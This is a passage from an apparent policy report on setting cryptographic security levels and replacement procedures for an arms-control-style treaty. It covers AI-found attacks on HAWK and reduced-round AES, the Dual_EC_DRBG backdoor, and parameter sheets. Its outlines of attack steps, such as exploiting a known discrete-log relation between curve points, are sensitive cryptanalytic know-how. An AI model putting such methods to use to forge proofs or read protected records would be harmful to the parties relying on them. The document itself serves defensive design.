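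Losses of this size remove most of a 128-bit method's safety. At 128 bits, a state spending $15 billion a year has one chance in five billion of forging a proof within a year. If the proof system lost 25 bits, as BN254 did, the chance would rise to about one in 150. The chance of finding a collision stays much lower because of the square rule. If a 256-bit hash lost 19 bits, as SHA-1 did, the same state would have roughly one chance in 100 million of finding a collision in a year.

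The table probably understates what states have known, because it includes only the secrets that became public. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors. The agency kept his work secret until 1997.

### Two attacks by an AI model in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each cost about $100,000 in computing.

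The first was on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition. HAWK was attractive because it was fast and had small signatures, which the conference talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) lists at 555 bytes. Its private key is a small table of polynomials, B. Its public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is a mirrored copy of B. Q gives the lengths of B's vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions.

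An attacker who knows Q has to find a very short vector in a lattice. By a common rough measure, this takes about

2^(0.292 × β)

operations, where β is the dimension of the hardest search. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, β was 452.

Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how Mythos reduced the dimension:

1. The polynomials have a symmetry that replaces the variable ζ with −ζ. Applying it to the private key gives a second table, τ(B).
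2. The combination V = B⁻¹τ(B) satisfies linear equations whose coefficients depend only on the public key. The attacker can therefore construct a lattice that contains V without knowing B.
3. This lattice has half the dimension of the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
4. Once the attacker has found V, another search of at most the same size gives a private key that works.

| Version | β before | β after | Rough measure | Full estimate, in logic gates |
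|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (test version) | 211 | 129 | 2^62 to 2^38 | – |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^132 to 2^75 | 2^150 to 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^274 to 2^150 | 2^288 to 2^182 |

Anthropic's announcement gives 2^64 as the earlier figure for HAWK-256. Straznickas and Weis also give unproven estimates of about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024.

The attack broke HAWK-256, which HAWK's designers had published as a target for attackers. Straznickas and Weis recovered two of its private keys. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores, or around 2^51 clock cycles. Each of the 2^38 "operations" therefore takes thousands of cycles, so multiplying 2^38 by the price of a Bitcoin hash would greatly underestimate the cost.

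HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 remain impractical to attack, but both fell far below their claimed security levels. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that a secure version would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

The designers therefore withdrew HAWK on 29 July. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) confirms the date. Reports from earlier that day, such as SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), still describe HAWK as a candidate. NIST added the withdrawal to its announcement the same day, according to the reference list of *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

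People had come close to the same attack. Fourteen months earlier, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that a suitable symmetry would weaken the keys, but they did not have one. Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step was missing, and a human researcher reached similar results in the week of the announcement. A codebreaking agency that read the 2025 paper could have taken that step at any time.

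The second attack was on AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds. Each round scrambles the data once more, and researchers attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, started from a 2013 attack in which the attacker prepares a table of everything the middle rounds can do, guesses enough of the key to undo the outer rounds, and looks for a match. Mythos found a fingerprint of the data that does not depend on one of the key bytes. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which reduces the work by a factor of 256. With other savings, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster and takes 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 steps instead of 2^99.

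The seven-round attack does not threaten full AES-128, which has ten rounds. The best attack on all ten still saves only about two bits over trying every key. The seven-round attack also needs the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The security engineer Jon Callas ruled out such an attack in a mailing-list post (Callas, 2026, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*). When Nasr and Carlini balanced messages, time and memory against each other, the improvement shrank to 2.7 bits.

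Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the contrast will last. Green argues on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that designers deliberately make ciphers messy, which leaves little structure for an attacker to exploit. A public-key method needs a neat mathematical structure with a secret way to reverse the computation. People have found only a few such structures, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. The HAWK attack used only known tools but combined them more thoroughly than anyone had before.

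### Neither rival can prove that it has no attack

Searching for unpublished attacks has become cheap. The $1 billion covert programme could pay for 10,000 searches like the one that weakened HAWK, at $100,000 each. Most would fail, but the state needs only one to succeed. The person who directed the HAWK search was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

Checking the results takes longer than finding them. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was right. But slow checking protects a treaty very little, because the attacks a cheater can use are the easiest to check. The cheater can run the program and see whether it recovers a key.

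Two rivals may also learn of a discovery at different times. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. If the HAWK signature had protected a treaty between the United States and another state, one side would have known of the weakness first. The companies published no method for the elliptic-curve findings of December 2026.

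A state can prove that it has an attack by breaking a challenge key in public, but it cannot prove that it has none. Inspectors would have to search its codebreaking agency, which no state would allow, and even then they could miss an attack described in a few pages of mathematics. Negotiating behaviour gives only weak hints. A state that resists a higher security level when the added burden is trivial deserves suspicion, but a state that can also break the stronger method will readily agree to it.

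Using a secret attack may also leave no evidence, because a false proof made with one can look exactly like an honest one. Collisions are sometimes easier to detect. Stevens developed a test that can recognise one file of a colliding pair without the other, which is how the MD5 collision in Flame was found. A verifier can run such tests only on records that the other state opens, and the tests work only if the secret attack resembles a known one.

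Outsiders can infer little about unpublished attacks. One example is the theory that the NSA knew of a weakness in elliptic curves by 2015. In support of the theory, the agency withdrew 256-bit curves that year but kept 3,072-bit RSA. It also advised suppliers that had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so.

On the other side, the NSA gave quantum computers as its reason, and NIST started its post-quantum competition the following year. An agency that expected everyone to change methods again soon would discourage an expensive intermediate step. The NSA also kept 384-bit curves for Top Secret data, and the federal government continued to allow P-256 keys on its employees' identity cards.

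The agency's urgency in December 2026 is consistent with its having just learned either of the weakness or that others knew about it. The theory remains speculation, but a drafter can allow for it without deciding whether it is true by making sure that nothing important depends on a 256-bit curve alone.

### Constants that one side chose

Somebody can also build an attack into a standard. The best-documented suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the bits of the x-coordinate of sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as the next s.

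In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out what would happen if whoever chose the points knew a number d such that P = dQ. That person could:

1. try all 65,536 values of the 16 bits missing from an output, which gives a short list of candidates for sQ;
2. multiply each candidate by d, since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number;
3. predict every later output, and with it any keys made from them.

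The generator thus had about 128 bits of security against most attackers and 16 against anyone who knew d. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA knew d, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. By then, intruders had replaced the point Q in Juniper Networks firewalls, apparently to use the back door themselves.

Similar doubts surrounded the NIST curves. The NSA derived P-256 and related curves by hashing "seed" numbers that it never explained. Hashing prevented the agency from picking a particular curve, but it could have tried one seed after another. If one curve in a billion had a weakness known only to the NSA, trying about a billion seeds would have been enough to find one.

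In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. People had spent years testing variations on a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. A generator started from the clock leaves far fewer seeds to choose from, so a deliberate search for a weak curve is now much less plausible. But an attack that works on all curves of that length would still work on one chosen innocently.

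The unexplained substitution tables in DES made the cipher stronger, but critics suspected for years that they hid a back door. Outsiders could not tell harmless constants from harmful ones, so a treaty should contain no constants that only one side can explain. The two states can jointly generate any constants they need, as they would a random challenge.

### Four ways to add margin

| Method | Attack that removes some of the bits | Attack that breaks every size | Back door known to one side |
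|---|---|---|---|
| Longer parameters | Survives if enough bits remain | Fails | Fails |
| More rounds | Survives if the attack cannot cover the extra rounds | The same | Uncertain |
| Two methods that must both fail | Keeps the level of the stronger one | Survives unless both break | Survives if each side supplies one |
| Hashes in place of algebra | Can lose bits, as SHA-1 did | Avoids algebraic shortcuts, but MD5 still fell | Leaves less room to hide one |

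Longer parameters protect well against partial attacks. After the HAWK attack, the proved cost estimate for HAWK-1024 was 2^182 gates, still higher than HAWK-512's original 2^150. Collision attacks reduced SHA-1's security, measured in bits, by about 24%. The same percentage loss would take SHA-256 from 128 bits to 98, within reach of a national budget in a few years, but would leave SHA-384 with 146.

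Longer parameters do not help against an attack that barely slows down as they grow. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, meant to match AES-128, in about an hour on a single processor core. They broke the largest version, meant to match AES-256, in less than a day.

A longer key can introduce a weakness. In 2009, Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich described an attack on AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations and does not work on AES-128. The attack needs several keys with a known mathematical relationship, so generating every key at random prevents it.

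The natural way to leave a margin in a cipher or hash function is to add rounds. For example, LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best attack on 13 of them used to take 2^86 work and 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. LEA would have been broken if it had only 13 rounds, but Anthropic reports no attack on the full 24.

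The parties can choose an existing function with many more rounds than known attacks reach. By 2024, researchers had found actual collisions for SHA-256 reduced to 31 of its 64 steps, whereas collision attacks on SHA-3 reached only about a quarter of its 24 rounds. The parties should not invent their own version of AES with extra rounds, because no standard chip would support it and few people would study it.

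The best protection against a method suddenly being broken is to use two methods, so that an attacker must break both. The treaty has to require both signatures or both hashes to be valid, because if it accepted either one, the pair would be as weak as the weaker method.

Combining two methods doesn't add their bits of security together, as Joux showed for hash functions in 2004. For example, if a commitment consists of an SM3 hash and a SHA-384 hash, an attacker can find 192 collisions in SM3, each starting where the previous one ended, in about 2^136 operations. Choosing one message or the other from each pair gives 2^192 long messages with the same SM3 hash, enough for two of them to share a SHA-384 hash as well. The combination therefore gives about 192 bits, no more than SHA-384 alone, but the commitment can remain secure if one of the functions is broken.

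The two methods also have to be independent. *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which post-quantum methods would remain secure if somebody solved the dihedral coset problem, a problem about hidden symmetries whose solution would help quantum computers attack lattices. A single advance could break two schemes with different names. Similar schemes don't always share a weakness, though. The HAWK attack does not work on Falcon, another compact lattice signature that NIST is standardising. Suppose each of two methods has a 10% chance of failing during the treaty. If the failures are independent, the chance that both methods fail is 1%. But an AI system that finds one attack may be good enough to find the other, so the real chance is probably higher.

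**Replacing algebra with hashes** removes the structure that attacks exploited to break SIKE and weaken HAWK. The treaty can use SLH-DSA for its firmware key and hash-based proofs for its filings. Hash functions also lose bits of security, but the public attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 gave years of warning. Even for MD5, whose collisions now take seconds to find, recovering an input from its hash takes about 2^123 operations by the best published method. SLH-DSA relies on properties closer to this preimage resistance than to collision resistance.

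This argument is weaker for Poseidon and similar proof-friendly hashes, which designers build from simple algebra. Anthropic reports that Mythos found attacks on Poseidon, SHA-1 and the Salsa20 cipher that each improve on earlier ones by less than a factor of ten.

### The case against large margins

Some cryptographers think that standards already have too much margin. Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped to design the BLAKE2 hash function, made the case in *Too Much Crypto* (2019). Designers choose the number of rounds when a cipher is new and nobody knows how well it will hold up. After ten years of study, attacks on good designs hardly improve, but users go on paying for the original caution. Aumasson proposed reductions:

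| Function | Standard rounds | Aumasson's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 |
| ChaCha20 | 20 | 8 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 |

SHA-3 would run about 2.4 times as fast and ChaCha about 2.5 times as fast. Aumasson also considers it pointless to worry about the difference between two attacks that are both impossible to carry out.

The July results support this argument in part. After 13 more years of research and a billion tokens of output from an AI model, the attack on AES-128 still covered seven rounds, so the nine-round version would also have survived. But an attack on LEA that had looked hopeless became practical in one step. Aumasson also relied on the slow progress of human researchers. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the researchers behind CryptanalysisBench, a set of codebreaking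 tests for AI models, who expect the models to match or exceed published attacks in some cases soon.

Margin has other drawbacks. A hybrid scheme needs more code, which creates more chances for mistakes. A longer official key length would not have helped the owners of the faulty Coldcard devices. Slower proofs may also lead the states to prove fewer claims.

These objections are stronger for users who can repair their systems. When researchers break a cipher that browsers use, browser makers replace it and later sessions are safe. A treaty verifier cannot repair a proof it has already accepted. If somebody publishes an attack in 2040, the verifier will have accepted 13 years of filings and will not know whether the other state had the same attack in 2030. The attack also harms an honest state, which can no longer use its old proofs as evidence.

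If the state has kept the training record, it can prove an old claim again with a better proof system. The new proof is only as secure as the commitment that ties it to that record, so the commitment needs more margin than the proof. The protection of secrets also needs more margin, because a state can't take back a record once the other side has read it.

The extra protection adds the least overhead to commitments. Replacing SHA-256 with SHA-384 adds 16 bytes to each hash, or less than 600 megabytes a year for the 36.5 million snapshots that the treaty's chips log. Hashing speed matters little here because the states hash each training record only once or twice.

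Aumasson's objection is stronger for proofs. Raising the queries' proved security from 128 bits to 160 would take about 47 more queries and add 0.85 MB to each filing, which is acceptable. But the field, usually 124 bits, and the internal hash, usually 248 bits, would then be weaker than the queries. Both would have to be larger, which would slow down every step of the prover's work.

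## Write the parameters and their replacement into the agreement

A treaty's technical annex should state a separate security level for each component, because a cheater attacks each one differently and with a different deadline. The parameter sheet below illustrates this method for the invented treaty. It is not a standard or a proposal, and other budgets or deadlines would give different numbers.

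### The inputs

The attacker is a state with a $15 billion codebreaking budget, which buys about 2^96 hashes a year at today's prices. If hardware improves quickly, the same budget buys 2^110 a year in 2046. The total over those 20 years is about 2^112, most of it from the last few years. After 2046, physical limits hold the attacker to around 2^111 a year, so the total by 2076, when the last secrets expire, is about 2^116.

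Each component needs a level of

log₂(work) + log₂(targets) + chance + margin.

The chance term is 30 bits, which keeps the probability of even one success below one in a billion. Collision searches need only 15, because of the square rule. The margin depends on the method:

- Hash functions and ciphers get 40 bits, about as much as SHA-0 lost.
- ML-DSA and ML-KEM get half as many bits again as the other terms add up to, so they can lose a third of their level and still be strong enough.
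- Proofs with proved soundness get 18 bits, since a theorem replaces most of the guesswork.

The weekly random value gives a cheater only about a week to forge any particular proof. But a cheater that will accept any false proof can start again every week, and its chances add up. Together, 1,040 weekly attempts to forge a proof are as likely to succeed as one attempt lasting 20 years, so the work term has to cover the whole treaty. Many short searches for a collision, however, are much less likely to succeed than one long search.

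### The parameter sheet

| Component | Attack | Deadline | Work | Targets | Chance | Margin | Bits needed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data commitments | Collision | One week | 104 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 164 | SHA-384 and SM3 together |
| Chip signatures | Private key from public key | One year per key | 112 | 20 | 30 | 81 | 243 | ML-DSA-87 |
| Firmware signatures | Forged signature | 2046 | 112 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 182 | SLH-DSA, category 5 |
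| Interactive spot checks | A lucky challenge | Immediate | 0 | 18 | 30 | 0 | 48 | Live challenges, error of 2^-48 |
| Filed proofs | Private attempts | One week or more | 112 | 0 | 30 | 18 | 160 | Hash-based proof, 160 proved bits |
| Archives: cipher | Key guessing | 2076 | 116 | 18 | 30 | 40 | 204 | AES-256 |
| Archives: key establishment | Private key from public key | 2076 | 116 | 18 | 30 | 82 | 246 | ML-KEM-1024 with P-384 |

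For data commitments, a state can compute 2^90 hashes in one week today and 2^104 in 2046. The five bits for targets allow for 1,040 separate weekly searches. SHA-384 gives 192 bits, more than the 164 needed. SM3 gives 128 bits, more than the 124 needed before any margin is added, so the commitment would still hold if SHA-384 failed. Each commitment also includes a 256-bit secret random number, which protects the data from guessing until 2076.

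The **chip signatures** have a million public keys as targets. Nobody has shown that an attacker can't share work between lattice keys, so the calculation subtracts the full 20 bits. The chips need 162 bits before any margin, which rules out ML-DSA-44, a category 2 scheme with roughly 128 bits. Its signatures would take about half the storage, at 2,420 bytes each according to Regenscheid.

The parties may soon have a more compact option for the firmware key. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* project page lists an April 2026 draft of extra SLH-DSA parameter sets for "limited signature use cases", and the firmware key qualifies because it signs a few updates a year.

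The error allowed per session in **interactive spot checks** depends only on the number of sessions and the tolerated overall chance of accepting a false claim. With 200,000 sessions, an error of 2^-48 per session keeps the overall chance near one in a billion. The sumcheck example would reach 56 bits with a 62-bit field instead of a 31-bit one. If inspectors instead open random parts of a training record and 1% of the record is false, 3,400 openings will miss the false parts with probability 2^-49.

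The **filed proofs** use rate 1/4, 177 queries and 40 bits of grinding. Under unique decoding, each query gives 0.678 bits, so the queries give

177 × 0.678 + 40 = 160 bits.

If the tables are as large as OpenVM's, combining the proof's columns would reduce the security of a 186-bit field by about 36 bits, to about 150, and 12 bits of grinding would raise it to about 162. The usual 248-bit internal hash would be too short, because an attacker who can compute 2^112 hashes would find a collision with probability about 2^-24. The proof therefore uses SHA-384 internally as well. Each proof would take up about 4 MB, and all 200,000 would take up about 800 GB.

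A 128-bit key is not enough for the archives. By 2076 the attacker would have about one chance in 4,000 of guessing a particular AES-128 key. If all 200,000 archives began with the same known text, it could expect to open around 50 of them. The states could also exchange AES keys by courier instead of establishing them with public-key cryptography.

### Three shocks

The numbers in the next table compare the level each component would have after a shock with the level it needs, excluding margin.

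| Component | 1,000 times the budget | Public-key method loses a third of its bits | Proof conjecture fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data commitments | Survive: 192 against 134 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Chip signatures | Survive: 256 against 172 | Survive: 171 against 162 | Unaffected |
| Firmware signatures | Survive: 256 against 152 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Interactive spot checks | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
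| Filed proofs | Survive: 160 against 152 | Unaffected | Survive: all 160 bits are proved |
| Archives: cipher | Survive: 256 against 174 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Archives: key establishment | Survives: 256 against 174 | Survives: 171 against 164 | Unaffected |

A budget a thousand times larger adds 10 bits to the attacker's work. That budget would be $15 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's economic output, and at today's efficiency the machines would need nearly six times the world's electricity. Against it, a proof with 128 proved bits would still fail this test, because the attacker would have about one chance in 64 of forging a proof during the treaty.

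If the cube-root rumour is true, elliptic curves would lose a third of their bits of security. P-384 would fall to 128 bits, and key establishment would depend on ML-KEM. If the chips had P-256 keys instead, each key would cost $110 million to break today and about $7,000 in 2046. By then the attacker could break around two million keys a year, more than the number of chips under the treaty. If lattices lost a third of their bits and the budget also grew a thousandfold, the chip signatures would be one bit short, and the chance of a break would be about one in 500 million.

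A designer who relied on the disproved capacity conjecture could have claimed 160 bits of security for the proofs with only 60 queries. The file would be about 2.6 MB smaller, but only 81 of those bits would be proved. An attack at the 81-bit level would cost about $450,000 at today's prices.

All three shocks leave the methods partly intact. But sometimes a method fails at every parameter size, as SIKE did, and then the treaty needs another method to replace it.

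### Who may declare an algorithm weak

The technical annexes of existing treaties change slowly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure, a change that the Executive Council recommends is considered approved if no member objects within 90 days, and it takes effect 180 days later. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing the type of nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning, and the listing took effect in June 2020.

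An objection under that procedure delays the change, which would benefit a state that can break the old method. It makes more sense to let either state unilaterally declare an algorithm weak, without giving evidence.

A state could abuse this power to force a switch to a method it can break. To prevent that, the treaty can name a standby for each component in advance and require both states to use it alongside the old method after a declaration. Checks under both methods must then pass, so a state that can break only the standby gains nothing. The old method would stay in use until both states agreed to drop it. To discourage false alarms, the treaty might limit each state to one declaration without evidence per component every two years, with no limit on declarations backed by evidence.

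The standbys for the invented treaty could be:

- SHA3-384 for commitments.
- SLH-DSA for chip signatures. A million chips would then produce one to two terabytes of signatures a year, which is tolerable in an emergency.
- Live sessions for filed proofs. A proof system that has lost too many bits for private filing may still reach 48 bits against fresh challenges. The treaty's 10,000 proofs a year would take about 40 sessions per working day.

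A standby cipher cannot protect an archive the other side already holds, so the state whose secrets are at stake should be free to change the cipher for new archives at any time.

Every entry also needs an end date. In the invented treaty, each entry would lapse after five years unless both states renewed it, and the standby would then take over automatically. Neither state could keep a broken method in use by stalling.

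### Reporting a weakness without revealing how one knows

A state that discovers an attack may want to protect the treaty but keep the method secret. Events in December 2026 show how this can work among allies. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which could then vouch for the discovery without describing it.

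A rival has little reason to trust such a confirmation. The two states could instead jointly generate a series of challenge keys, from short to full-length, so that neither knows the private halves. Anyone who publishes the private half of one shows that an attack works at that size, without revealing the method. If the treaty accepts anonymous solutions, a state can also hide that it knew of the attack.

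But solving a challenge can take a long time. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Marin Ivezic, whose sources said the laboratory with the new attack expected to need six months or more to demonstrate it. A treaty that waited for a demonstration would keep accepting signatures that a better-prepared state might already be able to forge. The power to declare a weakness without evidence avoids this delay.

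A warning can also reveal more than its author intends. Valsorda named 256-bit curves as the likely problem within hours of the NSA's advisory, although Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. A state that wants to hide which method is weak can declare several methods weak at once, or wait for the five-yearly renewal if the danger allows.

### Filings made before and after a break

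A break does not affect all old filings in the same way. Much depends on whether the verifier already holds its own dated copy.

| Filing | What the break allows | What the treaty should require |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment from before the break | Nothing new, unless the state had already prepared a collision | Keep it |
| Pedersen or KZG commitment from before the break | The owner can now open it falsely | Reject later openings unless a hash of the same data confirms them |
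| Signed log the verifier already holds | Nothing | Keep it |
| Signed log that appears later with an old date | Forgery | Reject it |
| Proof accepted before the break | Nothing, unless the state already had the attack | Keep it and prove a sample again |
| Proof filed after the break | Forgery | Reject it and use the standby |
| Encrypted archive | The holder can read it | No remedy |

An accepted proof can stay valid for as long as its claim matters, but it is weaker evidence because the state may have had the attack for years. A short look-back period would miss that case, which is the most dangerous one.

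If the break came at the end of 2039, the treaty would have 130,000 old proofs, and proving everything again would take 13 years at the usual rate. Checking a random sample would take much less work. If a state had forged 1% of its proofs, a random sample of 230 would have a 90% chance of including at least one forgery. A single forgery would have about one chance in 565 of being in the sample, so the verifier should also add the largest training runs. To make this possible, the state must keep the records behind its proofs, perhaps for ten years, and should have to explain any it has lost.

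Commitments need renewal earlier. Under RFC 4998, a 2007 internet standard for long-term archives, an archive can add a new timestamp on top of the old one if only the signature on the old timestamp weakens. If the hash function weakens, the archive has to hash the documents again.

In a treaty, even that is too late if the other state might already have found a collision, because it could hash whichever of the two colliding records it preferred. This is the main reason to use SHA-384 and SM3 together from the start. The parties should add a third hash while both are still sound, for example when published attacks have used up half of the 40-bit margin.

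### How fast a replacement can go

NIST's timetable for replacing RSA and elliptic curves runs to 2035, but within three days of the NSA's advisory, several large organisations set themselves much earlier dates. They include the two AI companies, the network company Cloudflare (2026) and two organisations that decide which websites browsers trust. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) and Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) set out their plans.

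| Organisation | Change | New date | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems to post-quantum methods | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner | Several years out |
| Cloudflare | Become fully post-quantum | 2027 | 2029 |
| Google | Stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys in Chrome | 15 March 2027 | – |
| Let's Encrypt | Offer certificates with ML-DSA signatures | Early February 2027, not a firm date | – |

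A certification authority vouches for a website's identity by signing the site's key. Starting 102 days after Google announced the change, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on an authority's P-256 key. Google encourages websites to replace their own P-256 keys but does not require it. Let's Encrypt advises sites to request 384-bit elliptic-curve keys or 3,072-bit RSA keys for now.

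All these dates are targets, and the organisations have yet to do the harder half of the work. Google began testing post-quantum methods in Chrome in 2016. Ten years later, 73% of human connections to Cloudflare use post-quantum key establishment but still rely on conventional certificates, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue post-quantum certificates by the end of March.

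Post-quantum signatures make the new certificates larger. Browser makers plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates, which put many websites' keys into one hash tree so that a single signature covers them all. A single signature could also cover many chip logs under a treaty if the verifier collected them in batches.

Web companies can move this fast because they control the software. Google can update Chrome on its own authority and most users will hardly notice. Sealed treaty hardware is much harder to change:

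- Both states must inspect new firmware before they trust it, since an update could hide a back door or a channel for leaking secrets.
- The chips accept the update because of a signature. If the firmware signature is what broke, the cheater can sign updates too.
- Some keys and algorithms are part of the silicon, so inspectors have to replace the part. If 100 inspectors could each handle 50 chips a day, a million chips would take 200 working days.

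Hurst points out that operators of national security systems may have to keep equipment running for decades and need to be able to change algorithms again without an outage. NIST published an updated paper on this ability, called crypto-agility, in June 2026. Treaty chips need it in their original design. Each chip should leave the factory with two firmware public keys from unrelated methods and enough memory for the larger standby signatures. It also needs a counter that can only go up, so the host can't reinstall old firmware that still accepts a broken method.

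Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that industries with old equipment can send its traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel as a stopgap. This works well for secrecy. A treaty could try the equivalent for signatures by placing a new device beside the old chips to re-sign their logs. But the host controls the cable between them and could feed the new device false logs, so inspectors would have to seal the cable as well.

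Replacement under a treaty could therefore easily take a year, even after both states agree. The margin has to withstand a known attack for at least that long.

### Signs of a bad parameter choice

A reviewer can spot many mistakes without checking any mathematics.

| Sign in the draft | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| One figure for the whole system, such as "128-bit security" | The same number can be enough for a commitment and too low for an archive | A row for each component |
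| A level with no assumptions beside it | A proof with "160 bits" may have 81 proved bits | The proved level, the level against the best known attack and the name of any conjecture |
| An interactive figure for filed proofs | An error of 2^-48 is fine for a live challenge, but a mining machine could find a passing attempt in about a second | The level of the non-interactive version |
| No end date | A state with a secret attack can keep the method in use by stalling | An expiry date and a named standby |
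| A 256-bit hash listed at 256 bits | Collisions take only 2^128 operations | The collision level, wherever one state writes both documents |
| No number of targets or attempts | A million keys can cost 20 bits | The number, and whether attacks can share work |
| Replacement only by mutual consent | The cheater has a veto | A declaration that either state can make alone |

The invented treaty's sheet counts every operation as one Bitcoin hash, which probably understates the work needed to attack lattices. The figure of 3,400 openings is based on the assumption that at least 1% of a false record's parts are false, but a cheater might need to change fewer.
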